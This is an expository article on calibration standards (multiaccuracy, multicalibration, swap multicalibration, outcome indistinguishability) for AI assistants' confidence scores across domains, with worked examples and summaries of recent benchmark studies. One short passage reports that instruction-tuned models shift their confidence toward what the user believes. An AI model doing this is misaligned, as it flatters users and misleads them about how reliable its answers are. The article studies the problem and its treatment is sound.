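# Multicalibration and related standards for an AI assistant's confidence across domains

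## How confidence can be right on average and wrong in every domain

A predictor is multicalibrated when its probabilities match the observed frequencies within each of many overlapping groups of cases, as well as over all cases together. Computer scientists proposed this standard in 2017 to make predictions about people fairer, such as predictions of whether a borrower will repay a loan. It has since been applied to AI assistants, which are chat programs built on large language models that can give a probability that each answer is correct. An assistant may be good at history and poor at law. If it gives the same probability in both, that number can be right on average but too low for history and too high for law.

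### Scores, labels and two measures of error

A confidence score is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that an answer is correct. A correctness label is a judgement of whether the answer was correct (1) or not (0). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the usual measures of calibration need only these two things, and most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already supply both. Researchers can get a score from the probabilities that the model computes for each piece of text it produces, or they can ask the model for a percentage. The two scores can differ. Users see only the text, so the stated percentage matters most for an assistant.

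An assistant is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *v*, a fraction *v* are correct. If it gives 200 answers with confidence 0.7, then 140 should be correct, but calibration doesn't depend on which 140 they are.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how often each confidence value occurs. Suppose an assistant gives 60 answers at 0.9, of which 48 are right (80%), and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right (60%). The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. In practice, confidence values rarely repeat exactly, so researchers sort them into bins, and the ECE depends somewhat on the bins they choose.

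The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and the correctness label, and lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The same 100 answers have a Brier score of 0.198. An assistant can push its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but this doesn't help anyone choose between answers. The same method doesn't work on the Brier score, because its expected value is lowest when each stated probability is the true one.

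The Brier score also has a drawback, because it combines two quantities. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, split it into the average squared calibration error and the variation in correctness that the confidence scores don't explain. For the 100 answers, the first is 0.006 and the second is 0.192. An assistant with a better Brier score than another may therefore still be worse calibrated.

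### One thousand answers at 80%

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, half about history and half about law, all at 80% confidence. It gets 475 of the 500 history answers right (95%) and 325 of the 500 law answers right (65%), which makes 800 out of 1,000. The assistant is perfectly calibrated overall, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence is 15 points too low in history and 15 points too high in law.

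The Brier score reflects the problem only indirectly. The assistant's score is 0.16, and it would be 0.1375 if the assistant had stated 95% confidence in history and 65% in law. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap. But someone who sees only the 0.16 can't tell whether the questions were hard or the stated confidence was wrong.

Detommaso and colleagues give a more realistic example, which pairs questions about US state capitals with requests for citations to theorems in functional analysis. A model that is perfectly calibrated overall could still be systematically underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) searched pairings of twelve models with four benchmarks. They found regions of overconfidence and regions of underconfidence in many of the pairings,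 though some had much the same bias throughout.

People nearly always ask an assistant about a particular domain. A paralegal who checks only answers with stated confidence below 75% accepts all 500 law answers, 175 of which are wrong. A history teacher who checks those below 90% checks all 500 history answers to find 25 errors. If the stated confidence had matched the actual accuracy, 65% in law and 95% in history, the paralegal would have checked the answers and the teacher wouldn't have.

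There is some evidence that when an AI doesn't warn users it may be wrong, they don't doubt it enough on their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked hard questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the advice almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Penalties for wrong answers reduced the effect but did not remove it.

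It is less clear whether calibrated scores would fix this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 people saw AI answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Confidence indicators changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. In accompanying interviews and a survey, people interpreted AI confidence in quite different ways. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator showed, so users apparently already apply a rough discount by domain. Calibrated scores seem necessary for people to rely on AI sensibly, but they are probably not sufficient.

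The assistant also needs to know its accuracy in each domain, for instance when a user says it is wrong. Suppose users object three times as often to a wrong answer as to a right one. In history, where 95% of its answers are right, an objection lowers the odds that an answer is right from 19:1 to 19:3, a probability of 86%, so the assistant should normally keep its answer. In law, where 65% are right, the odds fall from 65:35 to 65:105, or 38%, so it should normally reconsider. An assistant that assumes 80% in every domain ends up at 57% in both. It will keep its answer with too little confidence in history, and it will keep its answer in law when it should reconsider.

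Current training doesn't obviously help here. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe two biases in models trained to follow instructions and please human raters. These models tend to shift their confidence towards what the user believes, and they are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

Meta-calibration means that an assistant's confidence matches its reliability in each domain. The assistant that gave 1,000 answers at 80% confidence is calibrated overall but has no meta-calibration.

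### How well current models do

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability. There were 50 questions in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning about physical scenes
- high-precision mathematics
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a given chapter of a novel
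- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 while answering 55% of the questions correctly.

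The results by category are closer to the history-and-law problem. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated in mathematics. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions and slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones, so its errors ran in opposite directions. On unknowable questions, the better models stated about 25% confidence but were right far more often. This is a little odd for questions nobody is supposed to be able to answer. Perhaps some of the wrong options were easy to rule out, though the human volunteer got only 28% right. With 50 questions per category, small differences are weak evidence.

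*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models on six question sets. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and in judging whether a supplied answer was fabricated. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

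These sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built one, LifeEval, in which only difficulty varies. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the true probability. On the hardest version, within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

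Psychologists have long observed this in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but accuracy falls faster. If that holds generally, an assistant will tend to be overconfident in its weak domains and underconfident in its strong ones, and a correction that fixes only the average will leave both errors in place. The effect was much smaller in the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their ECE on LifeEval averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

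The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models still vary a good deal by domain. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering 750 trivia, 500 mathematics and 400 logic questions, with these calibration errors:

| ECE | Trivia | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.381 | 0.483 |
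| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.315 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.188 | 0.341 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.472 |

When Sonnet gave its confidence after answering, its expected calibration error (ECE) was about six times as large on logic as on trivia. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the logic error seems likely to be mostly overconfidence. If so, lowering confidence equally in both domains by enough to fix logic would leave the trivia scores far too low.

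The widest spread comes from two studies of the GPT-5.6 Sol family on mathematical work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its mean stated chance was 61.7% on the 87 conjectures that survived an audit. It settled nine of them (10.3%), which is impressive mathematics, but its ECE was 0.513. The scores still had some use for ranking, since the model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

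*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 proof challenges in theoretical computer science, reports calibration errors of only 4 to 12 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol at three effort settings. These figures are only loosely comparable with those from the conjecture study. The benchmark uses a root-mean-square version of the error and elicited confidence while the model was writing a proof, whereas the conjecture study asked for a forecast before any attempt. The conjecture list also contains only problems that the model had rated highly, which selects for overestimates. Even so, a calibration figure from one of these tasks shouldn't be applied to the other. Claude Opus 4.8 had errors of about 2 points on the same benchmark, but a checker accepted only about 2% of its proofs, and a model can get an error that small by stating very low confidence every time.

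Overconfidence remains the more common fault. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that all eight models they tested were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions that involve images. Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated on a companion set of text questions, was 10.1 points too confident on MMMU-Pro, and the most overconfident model was 59.6 points too confident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs gave 167 wrong answers in one test condition and stated more than 80% confidence for 120 of them.

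There is less public evidence for law and history. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions in six domains, including law and the humanities, and in its first published results, models from three labs led in different domains. But it rewards models for declining to answer when unsure and does not compare stated probabilities with outcomes, so it can't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right equally often in law and history. Developers rarely publish calibration results themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

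### The fairness problem behind the standard

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on this problem, describes a hypothetical lender whose algorithm predicts repayment. Members of one disadvantaged community repay less often on average. The algorithm is designed to distinguish good borrowers from bad in other groups, where lending is more profitable, and it gives everyone in the community the same low probability. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are perfectly calibrated within the community, but its creditworthy members still can't get a loan.

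One response would be to equalise errors across groups. One such standard, called balance, requires the average prediction among people who repaid to be the same in every group, and likewise among people who did not. Earlier work showed that a predictor can satisfy both balance and calibration only in degenerate cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose calibration and defend the choice with a deliberately artificial example about rain.

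An algorithm predicts the weather for ten winter days, a year ahead, in two cities. It gives each day an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two of the days in B. The forecast could hardly have been better, yet it badly violates balance, because the days that turned out sunny had an average rain forecast of 80% in A and 20% in B. The two cities are easy to tell apart, but nobody could have known a year ahead which days in A would be sunny. The mayor of A might still complain that her sunny days were as sunny as B's and that the forecast drove tourists away. On this argument, though, it is unreasonable to demand accuracy on a group that can be identified only afterwards.

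An assistant that correctly states 95% confidence in history and 65% in law will have been much more confident in its wrong history answers than in its wrong law answers. Under a balance standard, this is a defect, but the assistant could remove it only by stating a false confidence in at least one domain. The standard also groups answers by whether they turned out to be wrong, which is known only in hindsight. A group is usable only if we can tell whether an answer belongs to it when the answer is given.

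That still leaves many possible groups. Fairness work at the time mostly applied calibration to a few large ones, such as those defined by race or gender, and the loan example shows why this is too coarse. Protecting every possible subset would require essentially perfect predictions, which a small sample of data can't support. As a middle course, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who, once the outcomes are known, finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have missed a pattern, or those people may have been lucky. The algorithm is at fault only if someone could have efficiently identified the set from the data available beforehand.

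Multicalibration requires calibration on every sufficiently large group that a chosen kind of computation can identify, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes or by a small decision tree. The groups may overlap, and their definitions need not involve a sensitive attribute. Allowing richer computations strengthens the guarantee.

If calibration is checked only for "history" and "law" as whole subjects, an assistant can pass and still be miscalibrated on particular kinds of question within them. Suppose it states 65% confidence on all 500 law answers, and 325 are correct. If 250 of those answers concern statutes and are right 84% of the time, and the other 250 cite cases and are right 46% of the time, the stated confidence is 19 points too low for the statute answers and 19 points too high for the case answers.

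## Choosing how strict the standard should be

Whoever sets a standard has to decide which groups to protect and how much to require within each group. The least strict standard requires only that average confidence match accuracy. Stricter standards require a match at every confidence value, either over all answers or within each group.

### Four levels, from weakest to strictest

Let *x* be a question together with the assistant's answer, *p(x)* the confidence score and *y* the correctness label. For a group *g*, *g(x)* is 1 if the answer belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. E[ ] is the average over all the assistant's answers, and ε is the target error, the largest error the standard accepts. "True accuracy" means the long-run fraction of answers of some kind that are right. Detommaso and colleagues point out that a single answer to a fixed question may simply be right or wrong, so its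 own probability of being right may not be meaningful. A fraction over many answers doesn't have this problem.

Multiaccuracy requires average confidence to match average accuracy in every chosen group:

|E[ g(x) (y − p(x)) ]| ≤ ε, for every group g

Calibrated multiaccuracy keeps this condition and adds calibration over all answers taken as a whole, so the ECE must also be at most ε:

E[ |E[y | p(x)] − p(x)| ] ≤ ε

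Here E[y | p(x)] is the accuracy among answers with the same score. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) introduced the combination. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) reduce the two errors to one number by taking the larger.

Multicalibration requires calibration inside every group:

sum over v of |E[ g(x) 1{p(x) = v} (y − v) ]| ≤ ε, for every group g

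The factor 1{p(x) = v} is 1 for answers with confidence *v* and 0 for the rest, so each term measures the error in one cell, meaning the answers in one group that share a confidence value.

Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, defined swap multicalibration, which moves the choice of the worst group inside the sum:

sum over v of max over g of |E[ g(x) 1{p(x) = v} (y − v) ]| ≤ ε

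An auditor testing for ordinary multicalibration must use one group for all confidence values, but an auditor testing for swap multicalibration can choose a different group at each value.

Each level implies the weaker ones, with the same ε. Swap multicalibration implies multicalibration because choosing the worst group at each value gives a total error at least as large as that of any one group fixed in advance. Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy because it adds the absolute values of a group's cell errors, while a group's overall error is the sum of the signed errors, which can cancel. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) has short proofs of both steps, with a close relative of swap multicalibration as the strictest level.

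Multicalibration also implies calibrated multiaccuracy if "all answers" is one of the groups, as *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) states. That group is easy to forget, though adding it is trivial. None of the implications holds in reverse.

### Right averages and wrong scores

Suppose the questions an assistant receives are split equally among those about law only, medicine only, both (such as malpractice claims) and neither.

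| Kind of question | True accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Law only | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Medicine only | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Law consists of the "law only" and "both" rows, where accuracy and confidence both average 0.6. The same goes for medicine. Over all four rows, both average 0.7. The scores are therefore perfectly multiaccurate on law, medicine and all answers. But every score is off by 0.1. Answers at 0.7 and answers at 0.9 are each correct 80% of the time, and answers at 0.5 are correct 40% of the time. The ECE is therefore 0.1, so the scores fail calibrated multiaccuracy.

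Nobody would choose these scores by hand, but a very ordinary method produces them. If a developer fits correctness by least squares, with a starting value and one adjustment per domain, the result is 0.9, minus 0.2 for law and minus 0.2 for medicine. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) recommends fits of this general kind as the easy way to get multiaccuracy. But this one has no term for the combination of law and medicine, which is much harder for the assistant than either alone. It ends up overconfident about malpractice and underconfident about plain law and plain medicine. (Replacing each score with its observed accuracy would happen to repair this example completely.)

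Multiaccurate scores can be far worse than this. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, prove that such scores can be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, even when the groups are informative. A small version of their construction uses three independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of all answers. An answer is right exactly when at least two of the features are present, and the groups depend only on features one and two. Suppose the score is computed with the correct rule, except that feature three is counted as present when it is absent and absent when it is present. The score is perfectly multiaccurate, because feature three is present half the time in every group. But the score is always 100% or 0%, and half the answers are right in either case. Guessing from feature one alone would be correct 75% of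 the time.

### Calibrated overall but uninformative in law

Suppose instead that half of all answers are about law, and that in each half the assistant states 0.6 and 0.8 equally often.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy in law | Accuracy elsewhere | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Overall calibration is perfect, and confidence and accuracy both average 0.7 in law and elsewhere. These scores therefore satisfy calibrated multiaccuracy with no error, but confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 in every cell.

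The damage is worst in law, where the score carries no information about whether an answer is right. If a paralegal checks the answers scored 0.6 and trusts those scored 0.8, 30% of the trusted answers will be wrong, the same as if the paralegal had trusted a random half. Outside law, the score does separate good answers from bad ones, but the high scores should be higher and the low scores lower.

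The overall calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If law firms adopt the assistant and law grows from half of its questions to 90%, answers at 0.8 will be right 72% of the time and answers at 0.6 will be right 68% of the time, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed. If the scores had been calibrated in every cell, they would have stayed calibrated under any mix of law and other questions. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, count this robustness among the main benefits of multicalibration.

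### When the worst group changes with the score

The step up to swap multicalibration is harder to see with two domains, so this example uses ten groups and ten confidence values, with each value used equally often. Each group contains a random half of the answers, chosen independently of the other groups. At the lowest confidence value, answers in group 1 are right 10 percentage points more often than stated, and answers outside it are right 10 points less often. The same is true of group 2 at the next value, and so on up to group 10 at the highest.

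Each group's scores are correct at nine of the ten values and 10 points off at the tenth. Its multicalibration error is therefore 0.1 (the share of answers at that value) × 0.5 (the group's share of those answers) × 0.1 (the gap) = 0.005. But every value has some group for which the score is 10 points off, and the swap error adds up these errors across all ten values, which gives 10 × 0.005 = 0.05.

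With *k* groups, the swap error can be at most *k* times the ordinary error, and this example reaches that limit. A standard with five or ten domains therefore loses little by using the ordinary version. With a class of groups too large to list, such as all small decision trees, the limit is too large to be useful. Gopalan and colleagues explain that a small ordinary error means each group has few bad confidence values, but these values can differ between groups and together cover the whole scale. A small swap error means that one small set of values contains nearly all the bad ones for every group.

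They still regard the two standards as essentially equivalent, partly because the known algorithms for multicalibration already achieve the swap version by searching for the worst group separately at each predicted value.

The other reason is that rounding the scores turns ordinary multicalibration into the swap version, but allows a much larger error. If the ordinary error is 0.001 and the assistant rounds to multiples of 0.1, the bound on the swap error is 2 × √(0.001/0.1) + 0.1 = 0.3, which is too large for a useful standard. Anyone who needs the swap guarantee should measure the swap error directly.

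### The domain-average loophole

Even the strictest level has a weakness, because an assistant can meet it while stating the same confidence for every answer in a domain. Suppose the groups are history and law, which don't overlap, and the assistant states 95% for every history answer and 65% for every law answer, matching its average accuracy in each. Each domain then has a single cell with a correct score, so the error is zero for both multicalibration and swap multicalibration.

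Users can see from these scores that the assistant is less reliable in law, which is all that meta-calibration requires. But a paralegal with ten law answers sees the same score on each and can't tell which three or four to distrust. The lender in the loan example used the same tactic, giving everyone in a community the community's average.

Another assistant states 84% for law answers about statutes and 46% for those that cite cases, and its answers are correct at those rates. Its error on the groups "history" and "law" is also zero, so the standard can't separate the two assistants. Their Brier scores in law do differ, at 0.2275 for the assistant that always states 65% and 0.1914 for the one that distinguishes statutes from cases.

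Adding groups fixes this within the standard. Once "statutes" and "case citations" count as groups, a flat 65% confidence fails, and the assistant can pass only by giving the two groups different scores.

Overlapping domains can have the same effect without any finer labels. In the law-and-medicine example, accuracy averages 0.6 in each domain. If the assistant gives one score to each of the four kinds of question, it could use 0.6 for anything that touches either domain and 0.8 for the rest. These scores are calibrated within law and within medicine. But across all answers, those scored 0.6 are right 67% of the time, because they include two kinds with an accuracy of 0.8 and only one with 0.4. The scheme therefore fails if "all answers" is also a group. The only scores that pass exactly are the true accuracies, which are 0.4 for questions in both domains and 0.8 for the other three kinds.

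Even with a richer set of groups, multicalibration doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is right for each single answer. An assistant can state 84% for every statute question and meet the standard, even though some of the questions are easier than others. It makes sense to publish a Brier score next to any multicalibration result, so readers can see how much the confidence scores distinguish between answers.

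### Three ways to measure the error

A target such as "error at most 0.05" means little until the standard also fixes how to combine the gaps in different cells. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 law answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 900 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The worst cell is off by 0.5. The average absolute gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.032. The average squared gap, which is the gASCE, is 0.00376.

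Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the worst cell but ignore small ones. With a tolerance of 0.1, every cell must be within 0.1 of the truth after setting aside at most 10% of the group. The law answers pass because the ten at 0.3 fall within that allowance. The formulas for the four levels use the average absolute gap. Detommaso and colleagues use the average squared gap, which is related to the Brier score and puts more weight on large errors. In this example, the ten answers at 0.3 contribute 16% of the absolute error but 66% of the squared error.

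*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) treats the absolute and squared versions as the two ends of a family in which the gap is raised to a power between 1 and 2. The average squared gap always lies between the average absolute gap and the square of that average. A squared error of 0.01 therefore allows an average gap of up to 10 percentage points, while an absolute error of 0.01 allows one point. An average absolute gap of 0.01 guarantees that at most 10% of the group's answers are in cells that are off by more than 0.1. The reverse guarantee is loose, since a group that passes the worst-cell test at 0.1 could have an average gap of nearly 0.2.

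The average absolute gap is probably the best choice for a published standard, because readers can read it in percentage points. Even with this measure, papers code groups differently. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives answers outside the group a weight of −1 instead of 0, which can make the error up to three times as large for the same scores.

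The standard should also fix which confidence values the assistant may use. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn of a loophole in standards that judge only the worst cell and multiply each cell's gap by its share of all answers. An assistant could spread its answers over 1,000 slightly different confidence values, leaving about 0.1% of the answers in each cell. No cell could then exceed a tolerance of 0.01, however wrong its confidence. They close the loophole by measuring each gap relative to the size of its own cell. Adding up the weighted gaps across cells, as the average absolute gap does, also closes it. Rounding confidence values to a fixed grid keeps the cells large enough to measure and adds at most one grid step to the error.

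### Why small groups get more slack

All four formulas average over every answer the assistant gives, including those outside the group, so a group's error counts in proportion to its size. In the example where the score was uninformative in law, the average gap within law was 0.1. Law made up half of the answers, so the multicalibration error was 0.05.

Detommaso and colleagues build in a similar allowance by dividing the tolerance for gASCE by the group's share of all answers. The square root of gASCE, a typical gap in percentage points, then grows more slowly as groups shrink:

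| Group's share of answers | Largest average gap, absolute error 0.01 | Largest typical gap, squared error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 1.00 (no limit) | 0.32 |

The slack is needed because observed accuracy is noisy. If an assistant's true accuracy on a topic is 80%, its observed accuracy will typically be off by about 8 points over 25 answers and about 0.8 points over 2,500. If every group had the same tolerance, the smallest groups would often fail by chance.

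Guy and colleagues propose dividing each group's error by the noise expected in it and reporting the largest result. This weights each group's error roughly by the square root of the group's size, so an error in a group with 1% of the answers counts a tenth as much as the same error across all answers. In their tests on benchmark data, the measure was noisy without this weighting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead hold every group to the same tolerance but protect only groups above a minimum size.

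Noisy estimates for a small group justify more uncertainty about its calibration, but they don't make its errors less important. Suppose questions about children's drug doses make up 1% of use, and the largest acceptable average gap is 5 points. Under the absolute formula, ε must then be 0.0005 for every group. It is more sensible to give that group its own tolerance and collect extra labelled answers for it.

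### What each level is good enough for

Multiaccuracy is enough for questions about totals. A law firm can use it to estimate how many of this month's 10,000 answers are wrong, and a hospital can use it to decide whether to allow medical questions at all. Deciding whether to trust a particular answer requires more. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* lists several things that multicalibration provides and multiaccuracy does not, including fair rankings and confidence intervals that hold across many groups. Casacuberta and colleagues find that multiaccuracy still gives a limited guarantee. If some rule based on the groups predicts correctness 90% of the time, then trusting answers with a multiaccurate score above one half will be the right decision at least 80% of the time. If the best such rule is right 75% of the time, the guarantee falls to 50%, which is no better than chance.

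Calibrated multiaccuracy removes that limitation. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that the same 50% cut-off then does as well as the best rule based on the groups, up to a small error. Calibration alone wouldn't achieve this, because an assistant that is right half the time could state 50% for everything and still be calibrated. Multiaccuracy rules that out whenever a group's accuracy differs from 50%. If half of the answers belong to a group with 90% accuracy and the rest to a group with 10% accuracy, multiaccurate scores must differ from 50% by at least 40 percentage points on average.

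This level therefore suits an operator who applies one rule to all answers and cares about the overall result. It is also only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy, and Lu and colleagues list several applications in which it can replace multicalibration. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that one test-based version of the standard is equivalent to a form of this level.

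Multicalibration is the right standard when people in different domains act on the scores themselves. A paralegal and a history teacher each see only the assistant's answers in their own field, and they require different levels of confidence before relying on one. Good calibration over all answers doesn't help the paralegal if the scores on legal questions are unreliable. Multicalibration seems the natural default for a general-purpose assistant, provided that the groups overlap and are fine enough that the assistant can't meet the standard by giving every answer its domain's average accuracy.

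Swap multicalibration is worth the extra strictness when someone will look for the worst group at a particular score. For example, an operator might release every answer scored at 95% or above without review, and a regulator might then search for the kind of question on which that policy does the most harm. For large classes of groups, the swap error of a finished predictor can also be much easier to compute than the ordinary multicalibration error, as Okoroafor shows.

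## What meeting the standard means, and which decisions it supports

A single answer is either right or wrong, so it isn't clear what would make 70% the correct confidence to state for it, or make 60% or 90% a mistake.

The natural reading of a 70% score is that 70% of similar answers are right, but any answer is similar to others in many ways. An answer about a filing deadline in Texas belongs to several groups, with perhaps 65% of answers right in law, 84% in statutes and 55% in state law. Philosophers call the choice between such figures the reference class problem. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, point out that multicalibration avoids this choice because the scores must fit the evidence on all the chosen groups at once, though many different sets of scores can usually meet that requirement.

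We can't tell from outcomes alone which set of probabilities is true. In an example from Roth and colleagues, it rains on a random half of all days. Every day may have had a 50% chance of rain, or God may have picked the rainy days by lot before the start of time, so that each day's chance was 0 or 1. The weather records would be the same in both cases.

### A test instead of a true value

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace the question of whether a probability is true with a test. Take the assistant's answers and label them in two ways. The real label *y* records whether the answer was correct. The simulated label *ỹ* comes from a biased coin, which lands on "correct" with the probability that the assistant stated. A tester, which can be a person or a program, receives one labelled answer and outputs 1 or 0. The scores are outcome indistinguishable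 if every tester *A* in a chosen class outputs 1 about equally often on both kinds of label:

|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the tester's advantage. On this account, the scores model when the assistant is wrong, and they pass if the testers can't distinguish errors simulated from the scores from the assistant's real errors.

A simple test shows that the assistant that states 80% confidence for everything fails the standard. Half its answers are about law, and 65% of those are correct. Suppose a tester outputs 1 whenever an answer is about law and labelled correct. It outputs 1 for 32.5% of answers with the real labels (half of 65%) and for 40% with the simulated labels (half of 80%), which gives it an advantage of 0.075.

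The difficulty of the test depends on the information available to the testers, for which Dwork and colleagues define four levels. In the table, *s* is the size of the testers' computation, *q* is the number of queries a tester may make and *d* is the number of bits that describe each case. The sizes omit constant factors, including those in the exponents.

| What the tester sees besides the labelled answer | Matching standard | Size of a predictor that can pass |
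|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Multiaccuracy | s/ε² |
| The score for that answer | Multicalibration | s/ε² |
| Scores for any other answers it asks about | None | s × q^(1/ε²) |
| The predictor's code | None | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

The link to multiaccuracy runs in both directions. For any group *g*, a tester can output 1 exactly when the answer is in *g* and labelled correct. Its advantage is |E[g(x)(y − p(x))]|, which is the multiaccuracy error for *g*, so scores that pass all such testers are multiaccurate. Conversely, any tester that sees no scores can be described by two groups: the answers on which it outputs 1 if the label is "correct", and those on which it outputs 1 if the label is "wrong". Its advantage is at most the sum of the multiaccuracy errors on those two groups, so if each error is at most ε/2, the advantage is at most ε.

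Testers that are given the score can also pick out a single cell. In the earlier example, the assistant states 0.6 and 0.8 equally often in law but is right 70% of the time at both. A tester that flags correct law answers flags 35% of cases whether the labels are real or simulated, but one that flags only those scored 0.8 flags 17.5% of the real cases and 20% of the simulated ones. The difference of 0.025 is the tester's advantage, and it equals that cell's contribution to the multicalibration error. Conversely, any tester that uses scores corresponds to a pair of groups at each confidence value, and multicalibration on those groups limits its advantage.

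Keeping the error in each cell within a given tolerance can require a much smaller tolerance for a tester's advantage. Suppose every sizeable cell must be within 0.1 of the truth, the smallest group has 10% of the answers, and there are ten confidence values. Dwork and colleagues' conversion then requires every tester's advantage to be at most 0.0001. A cell can count as sizeable with as little as 0.1% of all answers, so even a 10-point error there is hard for a tester to detect.

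### What stronger testers can demand

The two upper levels require far more computation. If the hidden constants were 1, then with ε = 0.1 and testers that make ten queries, the bound would rise from 100 times the testers' size to 10^100 times. These are upper bounds, but Dwork and colleagues also show that much of the computation is unavoidable if counting cliques (sets of points in a network that are all connected to one another) is as hard as computer scientists believe.

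The proof uses the fact that counting cliques of one size reduces to counting slightly smaller ones. A tester that can't count large cliques can query the predictor about smaller ones and check whether the results are consistent. If testers do this at every size, a predictor that passes them all must in effect solve the hardest version of the problem. So in some situations, no simple predictor can satisfy even simple testers.

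This extra power comes from choosing the queries after seeing the case. If testers must make all their queries beforehand and keep only a short summary, a larger class of testers that see only the score can match them. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction tools, such as those used in criminal courts, should at least be able to query the tool. An auditor can check an assistant's multicalibration on known groups from a log of past answers and scores, but needs to query the assistant to check whether its confidence in a long legal argument fits its confidence in the individual steps.

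A tester's small advantages on individual answers can also add up. Dwork and colleagues bound a tester's advantage over *m* answers by *m* times its advantage on one. A limit of 0.001 per answer therefore guarantees an advantage of at most 0.1 over a hundred answers, but guarantees nothing useful over a thousand.

### Indistinguishable to whom?

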